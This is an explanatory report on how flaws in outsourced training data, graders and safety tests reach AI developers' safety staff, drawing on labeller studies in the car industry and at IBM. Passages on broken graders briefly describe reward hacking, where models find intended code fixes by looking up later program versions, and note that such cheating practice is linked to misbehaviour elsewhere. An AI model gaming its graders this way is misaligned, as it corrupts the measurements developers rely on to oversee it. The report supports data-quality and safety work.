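# How defects in outsourced AI training data reach developers' safety teams

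## Who supplies training data and where a defect can be noticed

Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train their models in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection, much of it from the web. In the second, post-training, it learns to answer questions, follow instructions, use software and refuse certain requests. Post-training depends on material that people make for the purpose: sample answers, ratings, exercises and the programs that mark them. Developers make some of this material themselves and buy the rest from outside companies (vendors). Labellers are the people who write, rate or mark the data, whether as employees, temps or freelancers.

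Some of what developers buy has defects, which are flaws in the supplied data, instructions or tooling that make it teach or measure something other than what the developer intended. A labeller or a vendor's reviewer is often the first who can notice a defect. The developer's safety staff, who are responsible for finding and preventing harmful behaviour in the model, may most need to hear of it. The vendor's managers and the developer's data staff, who buy the material and manage suppliers, are usually between the two groups. How quickly the safety staff hear of a defect depends on what the developer bought, how it bought it and what sort of defect it is.

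### What developers buy

The simplest product is an example answer. A labeller writes a prompt and a good response to it, and the developer trains the model to imitate the response, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

Preference ratings affect the chatbot less directly. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The developer then trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. When a labeller marks the wrong answer as better, the reward model can therefore also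 give higher scores to similar answers to other prompts.

Developers also buy problems from lawyers, doctors, programmers and other specialists. Each problem comes with a reference answer or a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer contains. A developer can train on these problems or hold them back for testing.

A training environment simulates a piece of work and has an automatic grader that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which the model has to build a pivot table. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. An exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive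 one, so developers have a reason to accept environments that their competitors also train on. One defect can then reach several developers, and each has to find it or hear of it separately.

The last product is safety tests. Labellers try to provoke harmful answers or judge whether a model's answers are safe, and the developer uses the results to decide what to fix and whether to release the model. A defect in these tests gives the developer wrong information about the model's safety, whereas a defect in training data teaches the model the wrong behaviour. The same suppliers may provide both tests and training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

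### How they buy it

There are five main arrangements. Contracts vary a good deal, but the usual division of labour is this:

| Arrangement | Who writes the instructions | Who checks the work | Whom a labeller can contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing agency | Staff of the developer, or of the vendor that hires from the agency | The same staff | Supervisors on the project; the agency about pay |
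| Managed labelling service | The developer sets the rules and the vendor's managers turn them into guidelines | The vendor's reviewers, then the developer on a sample | A team lead at the vendor |
| Gig platform | The developer or the platform's project managers | Other freelancers and automatic checks | A group chat or a support desk |
| Purchase of finished environments | The vendor, to the developer's specification | The vendor's engineers, then the developer's researchers in trial runs | The vendor's engineers |
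| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, after agreeing the scope with the developer | The evaluator | The evaluator's own staff, who deal with the developer |

The last column matters for how fast news of a defect travels. A direct channel lets labellers and the developer's staff communicate without going through the vendor's managers. A relayed channel passes through those managers or through a further company. An agency worker who sits with the developer's own team has a direct channel almost by default. A freelancer on a gig platform may not even know which developer the work is for. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that platforms very commonly list projects under nicknames without naming the final client. Workers also often have to sign confidentiality agreements, which close off other routes.

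Real arrangements mix these types. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports that the vendor GlobalLogic employs some of its raters on Google products itself and takes others from at least seven staffing firms. Raters from a staffing firm therefore have two companies between them and Google. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a worker at the outsourcing firm Sama in Nairobi, who said that staff there did their work for Meta inside Meta's own software. Shared software lets the developer see the labeller's output, but it doesn't give the labeller a contact at the developer.

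Workers who have an assigned contact may also get no answer. A freelancer on an expert platform told bianet (*Humans in the machine*, 2026) that team leads rarely responded to questions about bugged tasks or shifting guidelines, and that some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles. This is one person's experience of one project, but it fits the scale of the work, since few managers could talk with everyone on a very large project. Some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026).

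Engineers at vendors of finished environments, by contrast, know the product well but often cannot see how customers use it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the environments for reinforcement learning and how much for producing example solutions. A vendor in that position can report that a grader is faulty but not which model has trained on it.

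Nobody outside the industry knows how many companies stand between labellers and developers. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, published by the Dutch research centre SOMO in March 2026, gives the best public count. Using media reports, union statements and company publications, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva calls the mapping likely incomplete, so the 30 is best read as a minimum. Across the wider market, the business database Crunchbase lists almost 500 companies active in data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to name their annotation suppliers, and Anthropic told Stanford CRFM only that it used "a variety of third party data generation vendors". The 160 American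 data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed in 2025 named 28 different vendors, several of which are missing from lists of the well-known firms.

These figures count companies working in parallel. They do not give the length of any one supply chain, which matters more for how fast news of a defect travels. The evidence on chain length comes from single cases. One is Project Lily, in which contractors read and score real ChatGPT conversations. Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT* (2026), a Romanian summary of reporting by 404 Media, states that OpenAI's supplier Mercor organises the work through a recruiter, Crossing Hurdles. That makes two intermediaries, although a recruiter that only finds the workers may play no part in passing on their complaints.

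Money also affects which defects a vendor reports. Silva found that some vendors got between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client, while the large technology companies spread their orders over many suppliers. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry by 硅星人Pro, describes developers blacklisting suppliers whose data is a mess. A vendor that depends on one customer and fears being blacklisted has a reason to repair a defect without reporting it. How often vendors do this is unknown, since a successful quiet repair leaves no public trace.

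### What can go wrong

The most familiar defect is a wrong label, which occurs when a labeller misreads, misjudges or hurries. Dias found Brazilian labellers who had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds, for Meta through the vendor Appen. The posts covered subjects that included politics and floods. A reviewer can catch a wrong label by doing the task again. Some vendors also mix in items with known answers and score labellers on them.

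In other cases, the labeller passes the work to someone else or, more often now, to a chatbot. The same Brazilian labellers turned to ChatGPT under the time pressure. This is harder to notice than a wrong label because each answer may be good on its own. The developer loses the independent human judgement it paid for, and a reviewer can suspect the loss only from the pattern across many answers.

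Checks that compare labellers' work with the guidelines do not catch flawed instructions, because careful labellers follow them, agree with one another and pass. Re-doing a sample does not help if the reviewer uses the same document. A labeller who comes across a rule that makes no sense is likely to be the first to notice the problem, on the first day. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, one fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused 75 per cent of all poor or unusable work. The fact checker saw only a small part of the data, but the guess indicates that at least some labellers attribute poor work mainly to the instructions.

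A broken grader may reject correct solutions, so that the model learns nothing useful from the task, or it may accept bad ones. Reward hacking means earning a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. They described coding tasks in which the model could find the repair it was supposed to make by looking up later versions of the program. Widely used material has such faults too. 硅星人Pro reports that in a check of 138 tasks, only part of the public coding test SWE-bench Verified, 59.4 per cent had substantive problems, and that OpenAI stopped using the test. To find a grader's faults, someone has to read the step-by-step records of what the model did. Wright (2026), a researcher on Google's Gemini models, has a standing complaint that vendors fail to read them,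 made in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*.

Tooling can be misconfigured even when the task and the grader are sound. For example, a test machine that should be offline can reach the internet, or a rating page swaps the two answers and records each choice against the wrong one. Someone who looks only at the finished labels can't see these faults, but the labeller sometimes can, and so can anyone who reads the logs.

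### One wrong label, day by day

An invented case shows how the delay builds up. A developer orders 10,000 preference ratings on health questions from a managed labelling service. In one prompt, a user writes that they have stopped taking a prescribed heart medicine and feel wonderful. One answer congratulates the user, and the other urges them to speak to their doctor that day. On day 0, the labeller is short of time and picks the friendlier answer.

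On day 9, a reviewer at the vendor does audit sampling, which means checking a randomly chosen part of the work to judge the whole. The reviewer draws this rating, sees that it is wrong, searches for similar prompts and finds nine more like it. The discovery time, measured from when a defect enters the data until anyone notices it, is 9 days here.

The reviewer reports the defect to the vendor's manager, who waits to include it in the monthly quality report. The developer's data staff read that report on day 30. Relay time is the time between someone outside the developer noticing a defect and the developer hearing of it, which in this case is 21 days.

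The data staff ask for corrected ratings, receive them and close the ticket. On day 63 a member of the safety staff, trying to work out why a new model applauds people for dropping their treatment, asks where the health ratings came from and learns about the ten. Escalation time runs from the moment anyone at the developer knows until the safety staff know. Here it is 33 days. The detection delay is the sum:

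9 (discovery) + 21 (relay) + 33 (escalation) = 63 days

Suppose the developer began training on the ratings on day 14. By then the vendor's reviewer had known of the defect for five days, and a message to the right person would have kept the defect out of the model. The corrected ratings, which arrived after day 30, fixed the dataset but not the model already trained on it.

One part of the delay can be shorter because another is longer. If the reviewer had missed the rating and the developer's data staff had found it on day 40, relay time would be zero, because the developer noticed first. With the same 33 days of escalation, the total would be 73 days, ten more than before. A relay time of zero therefore does not prove good communication. When an instruction is flawed, a labeller may spot it within the hour, and almost the whole delay is then relay and escalation.

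All four dates are rarely available for real cases. Journalists, court papers and company statements often establish when a vendor or developer learned of a defect, but seldom when the safety staff did, so the escalation time is usually unknown.

### Why a safety problem can pass as a quality problem

Nobody in the invented case behaved badly. The reviewer saw an error and corrected it. The vendor's manager had an accuracy target to meet, and a batch of 10,000 ratings with ten wrong is still 99.9 per cent accurate if the rest are right. One GlobalLogic worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the required accuracy was 97 per cent, which would allow 300 wrong ratings in a batch this size. The data staff had to decide whether the batch was usable, and after the correction it was. Each of them asked whether the work was good enough to deliver or to pay for. Safety staff need to know what a model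 will do after training on the batch, and average accuracy is little help in predicting that. Ten errors that all reward the same dangerous reply may teach the model to give it, while ten errors scattered over spelling, tone and sports results would hardly matter.

Such clusters are also easy to miss. A reviewer who checks 200 of the 10,000 ratings at random has about an 18 per cent chance of drawing any of the ten, so the reviewer in the example was lucky. Audit sampling works well for estimating an overall error rate but poorly for finding a rare error with serious effects. A developer can improve the odds by checking more ratings in areas where mistakes would be dangerous, but someone has to tell the vendor which areas those are.

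Exploitable graders raise the same difficulty, with more serious consequences. A task that the model can cheat on wastes the buyer's money. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing costs for each task during training. Such a task also gives the model practice in cheating, which matters to safety staff because Anthropic's experiments have linked such practice to misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. The usual remedy, discarding the task and asking for a replacement, solves the buyer's problem, but safety staff learn nothing from it about the models that have already trained on the task.

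Someone has to filter defects before they reach safety staff, because most are quality problems and safety staff who received every mislabelled item would soon stop reading. But the people who do the filtering each have only part of the information they need. The labeller and the reviewer know exactly what is wrong with an item, but often not which model it will train, or even whose model it is. The developer's data staff know where the data is going, but they may see only an error rate in a monthly report, with the ten heart patients counted among the other errors.

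## Car makers and their annotation suppliers

Engineers in the car industry have been more open about how they deal with their data suppliers than chatbot developers, who say little about it. Researchers have interviewed people at several levels, from the car maker down to the firm that labels the images. The interviewees describe in some detail how companies lose information about training data as they pass it on.

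The data trains a car's perception system, the software that recognises pedestrians, vehicles and road signs in recordings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). Labellers draw boxes around the objects in these recordings and mark what each one is, which the industry calls annotation. A car maker buys much of its software from first-tier suppliers, which buy components and services from second-tier suppliers such as annotation firms. The developer is the company that trains the model, which may be the car maker or a first-tier supplier. A first-tier supplier that trains the model buys annotation from a vendor and sells to a customer with its own safety staff.

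### Twenty experts and eighteen kinds of error

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with 20 people in Europe and the UK. Four interviewees worked for a car maker and three for an annotation firm. Others came from three first-tier suppliers, a quality assurance company, three universities and a research institute. Most interviews lasted about two hours, and the transcripts cover more than 50 hours.

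The researchers divided the transcripts into about 1,050 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of the researchers did this independently, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.8, which means their agreement was four fifths of the way from chance to perfect. This shows that they read the transcripts similarly, but it doesn't show whether the interviewees were right.

The sorting produced 64 themes. Saeeda and colleagues dropped every theme with three mentions or fewer and kept 18 types of error in three groups. The table's rows are these groups, and its columns separate flaws in the data from flaws in the way people work.

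| Group | Flaws in the data or labels | Flaws in how the work is organised |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes such as colour; missing rare cases; too many common conditions such as sunshine; sensors out of step | No feedback loop; gaps in privacy and compliance measures |
| Accuracy | Wrong class of object; misplaced boxes; too much or too little detail; labels skewed by bias | Insufficient guidance |
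| Consistency | Labellers who disagree; labels that do not line up between camera, radar and lidar | Ambiguous instructions; labellers who do not know the purpose; misaligned hand-offs; little review and logging; no common standards |

Experts raised communication problems most often. The most common complaint was insufficient guidance in the accuracy group, ambiguous instructions in the consistency group, and the missing feedback loop and biased selection of scenes in the completeness group. These counts measure how often experts mentioned each problem, which may differ from how often it occurs. The cut-off also removed themes that few people raised, however serious.

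Four practitioners assessed the classification in a questionnaire: a safety expert at a car maker, an engineer at a first-tier supplier and two people from the second tier. All found it useful. The safety expert compared it to the lists engineers keep of the ways a part can fail. One second-tier expert wanted a risk score that combined severity with probability. Their answers are good evidence that people in the industry recognise these errors, but they can't establish how common each one is or which causes which, because nobody compared the list with a sample of real labels. One of the four authors also works for Kognic, an annotation firm with a stake in how responsibility is divided between such firms and their clients.

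### A pedestrian rule on its way down

No interviewee followed a single requirement through the whole chain, so the route described here combines several accounts. It starts with what the car maker wants. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) quotes someone at a supplier whose customers send very abstract requirements, such as never missing a single pedestrian. The supplier breaks these down until each component has a requirement it can meet.

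A university researcher told Saeeda and colleagues about labelling guidelines that asked for "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining relevance, so labellers interpreted the word differently. Nobody was sure, for instance, whether a person on a scooter counted. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper based on the same interviews, gives construction workers as another doubtful case.

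The annotation firm may then rewrite the instruction. One of its experts said that clients often provide guidelines and that the firm frequently revises them for efficiency, because labellers should not have to read 140 pages. This is reasonable, since a labeller in a hurry will not consult a document that long. But whoever shortens it has to judge which details matter for safety, and the client may never have explained that. It is unclear from the interviews whether clients approve the shorter version.

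Finally, the labeller who applies the rule may not know what it is for. According to a machine-learning expert at a first-tier supplier, labellers often say that they could do better if they knew what the data was meant to train. They may also have little time. Heyn and colleagues give 20 seconds per image as an example of a limit. Interviewees in the companion paper said that labellers skip unusual cases to meet quotas, and that a supervisor who reads the rule differently may change a label.

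If annotators don't draw a box around the person on the scooter, the model learns to ignore such people, because training normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. The car maker's request for no missed pedestrians is then not met, even though everyone further down the supply chain may have followed their instructions.

Saeeda and colleagues call the loss of information between companies a misaligned hand-off. The same university researcher described it most directly, saying that car makers define requirements but may not share them with suppliers, and that the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach labellers. Saeeda and colleagues cite five other interviewees, two of them at the car maker, on related problems such as poor documentation and the lack of shared tracking tools. However, they quote only the researcher, an academic observer, on the loss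 across several companies.

In the other quotation on hand-offs, a machine-learning expert at the car maker said that teams that annotate in-house may explain the details in meetings instead of documenting them, and that people easily forget what they heard. Outsourcing is therefore not the only reason details get lost. An outside contract may even help, since it forces someone to write the requirement down.

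Writing down a rule does not preserve the reason for it. An expert at the annotation firm mentioned clients who insist on boxes accurate to within ten pixels. A testing expert at the car maker warned that boxes that are too small cause problems in collision avoidance, because the car then underestimates the size of the obstacle. A ten-pixel tolerance treats boxes that are too small and too large alike, so a labeller who knew only the tolerance would have no reason to err on the large side.

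### A defect report on its way up

Saeeda and colleagues cite a data engineer at the car maker who said that labellers lacked channels for clarifying instructions. The same engineer and a university researcher also said that labellers had no way to flag unusual cases. This is evidence that some reports fail at the first step, though it comes from people who would have received the reports and not from labellers.

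The next step is from the annotation firm to its client. A quality expert at the firm called the missing feedback loop the most striking gap in the process, because teams cannot adjust during annotation and so repeat their mistakes. In the companion paper, the same expert describes a cut in manual checks from 10 to 5 per cent of the work. If reviewers choose labels at random and always recognise a certain error, on average they first catch it in the tenth label that contains it when they check 10 per cent of labels, and in the twentieth when they check 5 per cent.

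Communication from developers to annotation suppliers is better documented. An expert at the annotation firm described adding a new property to the requirements and sending finished batches back for correction. Developers also find bad labels themselves. A research engineer at a first-tier supplier said that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging the model. The head of research at the same company recalled being unable to trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. Without a record linking problems to versions, a developer that has found a flawed annotation rule still does not know which batches to replace.

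No interviewee described a particular defect passing from the developer's engineers to safety staff, so this last step is an inference. The car maker's safety expert who reviewed the classification thought it would help safety, perception and data quality teams talk to one another and find the causes of failures. This suggests that safety staff take part in such investigations.

Nobody gave dates, so relay time and escalation time are both unknown. The only duration on record is the months of debugging, which were discovery time if nobody had noticed the flaw before, or relay time if a labeller had noticed it long ago and had nobody to tell. In the second case, a better reporting channel could have saved most of those months.

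Some companies appear to do better. Saeeda and colleagues also describe firms that keep numbered versions of their guidelines and refine them with feedback. One interviewee at the annotation firm said that tool developers, labellers and product owners meet before they settle the requirements. These may be different companies from the ones with the problems, or the same companies may follow these practices only some of the time.

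### How contracts shape the exchange

Heyn and colleagues studied the business side three years earlier. Between December 2021 and April 2022 they held seven group interviews with 19 people from three car makers, a supplier and an annotation company, all active in the Swedish car industry. They then presented their findings to a workshop of 25 practitioners, five of whom they had already interviewed. Eric Knauss worked on both this study and the 2025 one, so the two are not fully independent.

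Car makers traditionally send a specification to several suppliers and pick the cheapest. One interviewee said that this was already hard with ordinary software and practically impossible with machine learning, because nobody can write down in advance exactly what data the model will need. The interviewee's company wanted to make changes without repeating the whole commercial process, so it chose suppliers it could talk to over the cheapest one, and even over the one that seemed most accurate.

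When every change to the instructions reopens price negotiations, vendors have a reason to settle doubtful cases without asking the client, and clients to keep a flawed rule until the next contract. Heyn and colleagues did not measure any delays this causes.

Suppliers' secrecy adds to the delay. An interviewee said that suppliers regard the details of their work as intellectual property, so a client normally sees them only at joint reviews on site. If these reviews took place every three months and people raised problems only there, the client would hear about a defect six weeks, on average, after someone noticed it.

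Contracts also need a measure of quality, and neither side had a good one. An interviewee on the buying side did not know how to tell whether annotations met the level the company had asked for. Someone at the supplier said that car makers pressed for clearer measures, but that suppliers found them very hard to devise. It is easy to count how many pixels a box is off, but a vendor can meet a precision target and still assign classes inconsistently. In one developer's experience, this inconsistency was a bigger problem. Hundreds of labellers had interpreted the specification differently, so they gave the same type of object different classes in different images.

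The workshop ranked consistency as the most pressing problem with annotation, but by only one vote. Consistency received five of the 31 votes (16 per cent), and three other topics received four each.

Car makers have their own reason to check a supplier's assurances, whatever the law may require suppliers to report. One interviewee said the company had to prove its own diligence in case of a lawsuit, and that believing the supplier was not enough.

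### Late discovery outside the car industry

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that late discovery of data problems was common in other fields. The Google Research team interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa between May and July 2020. Most worked on applications in health, farming, the environment or credit, and a few on public safety, including self-driving cars. The researchers coined the term "data cascade" for a chain of events in which a data problem causes growing harm at later stages.

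Of the 53 practitioners, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more in a given project. The 92 per cent figure is the share of people who reported at least one cascade when interviewed about data problems, though it is sometimes read as a failure rate. The share of projects or datasets with a cascade could be much lower.

Some cascades took two to three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use. These slowest cases arose from conditions in the physical world. For example, a team in India trained a model to detect traffic violations and found that it failed when the weather moved a camera slightly. Such delays are weak evidence about communication, because nobody could have reported the failure before the camera moved.

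Poor documentation between organisations, which 11 of the 53 had experienced, is closer to the car makers' problem. A robotics team lost four months of medical data because collaborators changed the data's format without understanding the context. People usually discovered such problems while going through the data by hand, often by chance. An aquaculture team saved a large part of its dataset because its detailed field notes recorded the time of a lunch break, which explained an oddity in the data. The teams with the fewest cascades checked their data at every step, ran their models often and stayed in close contact with the people who collected the data.

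Neither this study nor the two on cars can show how long a typical defect goes unnoticed. Interviewees can only describe defects that somebody eventually found, and they may misremember when. They may also see the other side's faults more clearly than their own. The annotation firm complained about long guidelines, and its clients complained about inconsistent labels. All three teams interviewed engineers, managers and researchers, so any account of what labellers knew, or whether they tried to report it, is second-hand.

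### Do the findings hold for language models?

Someone labelling a street scene usually has a fact to get right, such as whether a person was standing at the kerb, but someone choosing between two chatbot answers often does not. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had experience of annotation. It distinguishes five sources of trouble (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity) and argues that each may need a different remedy.

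Defects can take longer to find in preference ratings than in vehicle labels because disagreement is harder to interpret. If two labellers put the same vehicle in different classes, a reviewer knows that one of them is wrong or that the rule is unclear, whereas two raters who prefer different answers may both have done what the developer wanted. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement does not necessarily mean much for preference ratings, so vendors of such ratings lose an easy way to spot defects. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement when they collected early preference data. That is sensible where tastes differ, but it would also have kept raters who had misunderstood the task.

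The difference is one of degree. Deciding whether a pedestrian is "relevant" takes judgement, while a programming exercise or a question about drug doses may have a right answer. Instructions about which dangerous requests a chatbot should refuse are probably most like the pedestrian rule. They are also written for a purpose but applied to cases that nobody foresaw, so the purpose can be lost in the same way.

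Some direct evidence comes from language work. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 practitioners, six of whom worked on language tasks such as translation and hate speech detection. Keeping many data workers consistent was a recurring struggle, and their paper, *The Grind for Good Data*, recommends constant, quick communication between annotators and project managers. However, a second person could check the labels in most of these tasks, which makes them more like labelling street scenes than rating chatbot answers.

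The supply chains differ as well. A chatbot developer often buys directly from a vendor, without a first-tier supplier in between, so defect reports pass through one fewer company. But car makers and their suppliers work under safety standards that require them to document their decisions. By contrast, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of outsourced data work, describes some labelling platforms that do not allow workers to give feedback at all. On those platforms, a shorter supply chain does little to help labellers report defects.

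Developers can keep communication with labellers open through a vendor's managers if they put work into it. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a Meta model that picks out objects in images, describes weekly meetings with the annotation vendor, a chat thread and a shared spreadsheet in which the researchers answered questions about doubtful cases. They added new cases to the guidelines as these came up. The researchers still communicated with the labellers through the vendor's managers, an arrangement that *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compares with direct contact. The SAM 3 team credits the routine with reducing repeated errors but gives no figures. With weekly meetings, a question that had reached the vendor's managers would wait seven days at most.

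## A study of labellers with and without direct contact to researchers

Interviews can show that labellers often have no way to reach the people who use their data, but not how much difference direct contact would make. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, published in October 2025 by Sara Rosenthal, Maeda Hanafi and three colleagues at IBM, comes closer to measuring that difference. It compares two groups of labellers who did the same kind of work from May 2024 to May 2025. One group could message the researchers at any time. The other worked for a vendor and could reach the researchers only through the vendor's representative.

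### The task

The labellers wrote conversations for testing chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search program finds passages in a fixed collection of documents that seem relevant to the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer based on them. The method is meant to keep the chatbot from making things up.

At each turn the labeller typed a question and received an answer with at least three passages. The labeller marked each passage as relevant or irrelevant, searched for better ones, asked the system for a new answer and corrected anything in it that the passages did not support. A useful test has to be difficult for the chatbot, so labellers could drop a question that it answered correctly at once. They could not change earlier turns, because later questions depended on them.

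Rosenthal and colleagues judged difficulty by counting the turns in a conversation, the answers the labeller had to correct, the searches and the different relevant passages. They treated high counts as only a rough sign of quality, because a long conversation can still be poor. They also recorded how many conversations reviewers accepted.

The seven internal labellers worked for IBM. They contacted the researchers by email, Slack and video call, and got immediate, personal replies. The 40 external labellers sent their questions through the vendor's representative, who met the researchers once a week. The representative got the answers in a batch and decided how to share them with the labellers.

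### Results

Both groups began with a pilot, and both made their conversations too easy. The researchers gave both groups the same criticism, added examples to the instructions and built hints and a checklist into the software. They also met the internal labellers by video and gave them a second small pilot, with some feedback while they worked. The groups then started the main phase.

| Average per conversation | Pilot, external | Pilot, internal | Main phase, external | Main phase, internal |
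|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

In the main phase, the internal labellers also searched twice as often as the external ones, 12.7 times per conversation compared with 6.2. The external figures leave out the weakest work, because the vendor's checkers had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations.

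Much of the gap comes from the internal group's longer conversations. Per conversation, the group corrected more than twice as many answers and found more than twice as many passages as the external group, but per turn the differences were only about 30 per cent. The instructions may explain the difference in length. *MTRAG* (2025), the paper on a public benchmark that IBM built from the internal group's conversations, states that labellers had to write six to nine turns or more. The external group probably had a lower minimum, since the vendor's checkers would otherwise have been unlikely to pass conversations that averaged 4.2 turns, but neither paper confirms this.

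Reviewers accepted 87 per cent of the internal group's conversations and 69 per cent of the external group's. If the reviewed conversations were typical, only about 42 per cent of the original 800 would have passed both the vendor's check and IBM's. But the reviewers were the internal labellers, who may have preferred their own group's work. Rosenthal and colleagues defend the reviewers by pointing out that an automatic check had flagged 74 per cent of the external conversations they rejected, but this is weak support because the check had also flagged 60 per cent of those they accepted. Reviewers also accepted 72 per cent of a set of machine-written conversations, even though these drew on fewer different passages than either group's, so the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how demanding a conversation is.

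IBM put only the internal group's accepted conversations into the benchmark and set the other accepted ones aside as possible training data. A fault that reviewers missed in the external group's work could therefore reach a model through training.

In February 2025 the researchers surveyed both groups. All seven internal labellers put the main steps of a turn in the expected order: question, passages, answer. Three of the ten external labellers who said they had written more than 100 conversations did not put the steps in that order. A labeller who corrects the answer before checking the passages may be correcting it against the wrong passages. External labellers spent 30 to 45 minutes on each conversation, so these three had apparently each done at least 50 hours of work without anyone correcting their mistake. They may instead have misread the survey question.

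### What else differed between the groups

The vendor's labellers were paid for each accepted conversation, while internal labellers were paid by the hour. The vendor's labellers therefore got no extra pay for the time an extra turn took. Internal labellers spent 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, about twice as long as the vendor's labellers.

The internal labellers were also more experienced. Five of the seven had done annotation for at least five years, whereas 16 of the 24 external labellers who answered the survey had done it for less than three. Technical knowledge is a less likely explanation, because more of the external group rated their understanding of AI as competent. Both groups were trained with slides, but the internal group also had live meetings, while the external group had videos.

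The pilot is the best evidence that contact mattered. The internal group was presumably more experienced then too, yet the two groups produced similar conversations. The gap opened after the researchers began giving feedback. However, the difference in how the groups were paid could also explain this pattern. Easy conversations take little time however workers are paid, but once the researchers asked for harder ones, only the hourly workers earned more for the extra effort.

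Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not controlled and that pay may have affected quality. A fairer test would give a random half of the vendor's labellers a direct channel and leave their pay unchanged. Without such a test, nobody can say how much of the 30 per cent advantage per turn came from contact rather than from hourly pay, experience and training.

### A small group as an early warning

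Two further observations in the study relate more to detection delay. The researchers never received feedback from the external group on the training materials. In the early phases, the internal labellers had already told the researchers about many of the faults they later found in the external group's conversations. One was the difficulty of using the software to find different passages for each part of a conversation.

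It is unclear why the external group offered no criticism unprompted. Their conversations show that they had trouble with the task. They may have told the representative, who then dealt with the problem, or they may not have bothered because complaining was unpaid. IBM had no direct contact with them, but 24 of the 40 completed the survey. Labellers who volunteer no criticism through an intermediary may therefore still answer specific questions.

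The internal group could give early warning because both groups used the same instructions and software. If an internal labeller finds an instruction unclear, they can ask about it on Slack, and the researcher can rewrite it for everyone. The internal labellers are IBM staff, so when they are the first to notice a defect, its relay time is zero. The researchers used the internal labellers' comments to improve the guidelines and videos for the external group.

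The external group wrote about 5,000 conversations, or nearly 100 a week if it worked at a steady pace over the year. At that pace, a faulty instruction would have affected up to 100 more conversations for each week it stayed in place. Writing 100 conversations took at least 50 hours.

The warning has to come before the larger group starts. At IBM, the external group's conversations contained faults that internal labellers had already reported, so in those cases the correction came too late or did not reach the external group. The study gives no dates for the reports or corrections, so readers cannot work out how many days the arrangement saved. A developer could improve the timing by having the small group do the task for a week or two first.

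A small group will also miss rare problems. The internal labellers wrote about 1,500 conversations, an average of 125 a month, while the external group wrote 417 a month. A fault that appears in one conversation in 1,000 has a 12 per cent chance of turning up in a month of the internal group's work, compared with 34 per cent for the external group's.

Other faults arise only at the vendor, so the internal group never encounters them. A vendor's manager may alter an instruction before it reaches the labellers, as Saeeda and colleagues heard in the car industry. Labellers may also hurry because of how the vendor pays them. The small internal group has its own peculiarities. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), which describes a later IBM benchmark with conversations written by the same labellers, warns that material from so few people probably reflects their biases.

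Rosenthal and colleagues recommend that the small internal group also review and repair the large external group's work. The internal group attached its comments to individual turns, so labellers could see what needed fixing, whereas reviewers on an OpenAI project discussed later had to withhold their reasons. But each review took 30 to 45 minutes. Reviewing all 5,000 external conversations would have taken at least 2,500 hours, more than the internal group needed to write its own 1,500 conversations. The seven people in the internal group could test the instructions for the 40 external labellers far more easily than they could check all of their work.

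### Two arrangements at Meta

Two papers from Meta describe channels between IBM's two extremes. For *SAM 3*, a chat thread and question sheet meant that written questions did not have to wait for the weekly vendor meeting. The vendor's checkers reviewed about 10 per cent of the labels. The researchers also looked at small samples themselves and gave feedback every week, so they did not rely entirely on what the vendor told them.

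The labellers on that project could also reject a task when they were unsure. They worked on Meta's own annotation platform, so Meta could have counted the rejections to find out which phrases confused people, without anyone having to write a report. The paper does not state whether Meta did this. Labellers probably lost little pay by rejecting a task, because the vendor paid them by the hour.

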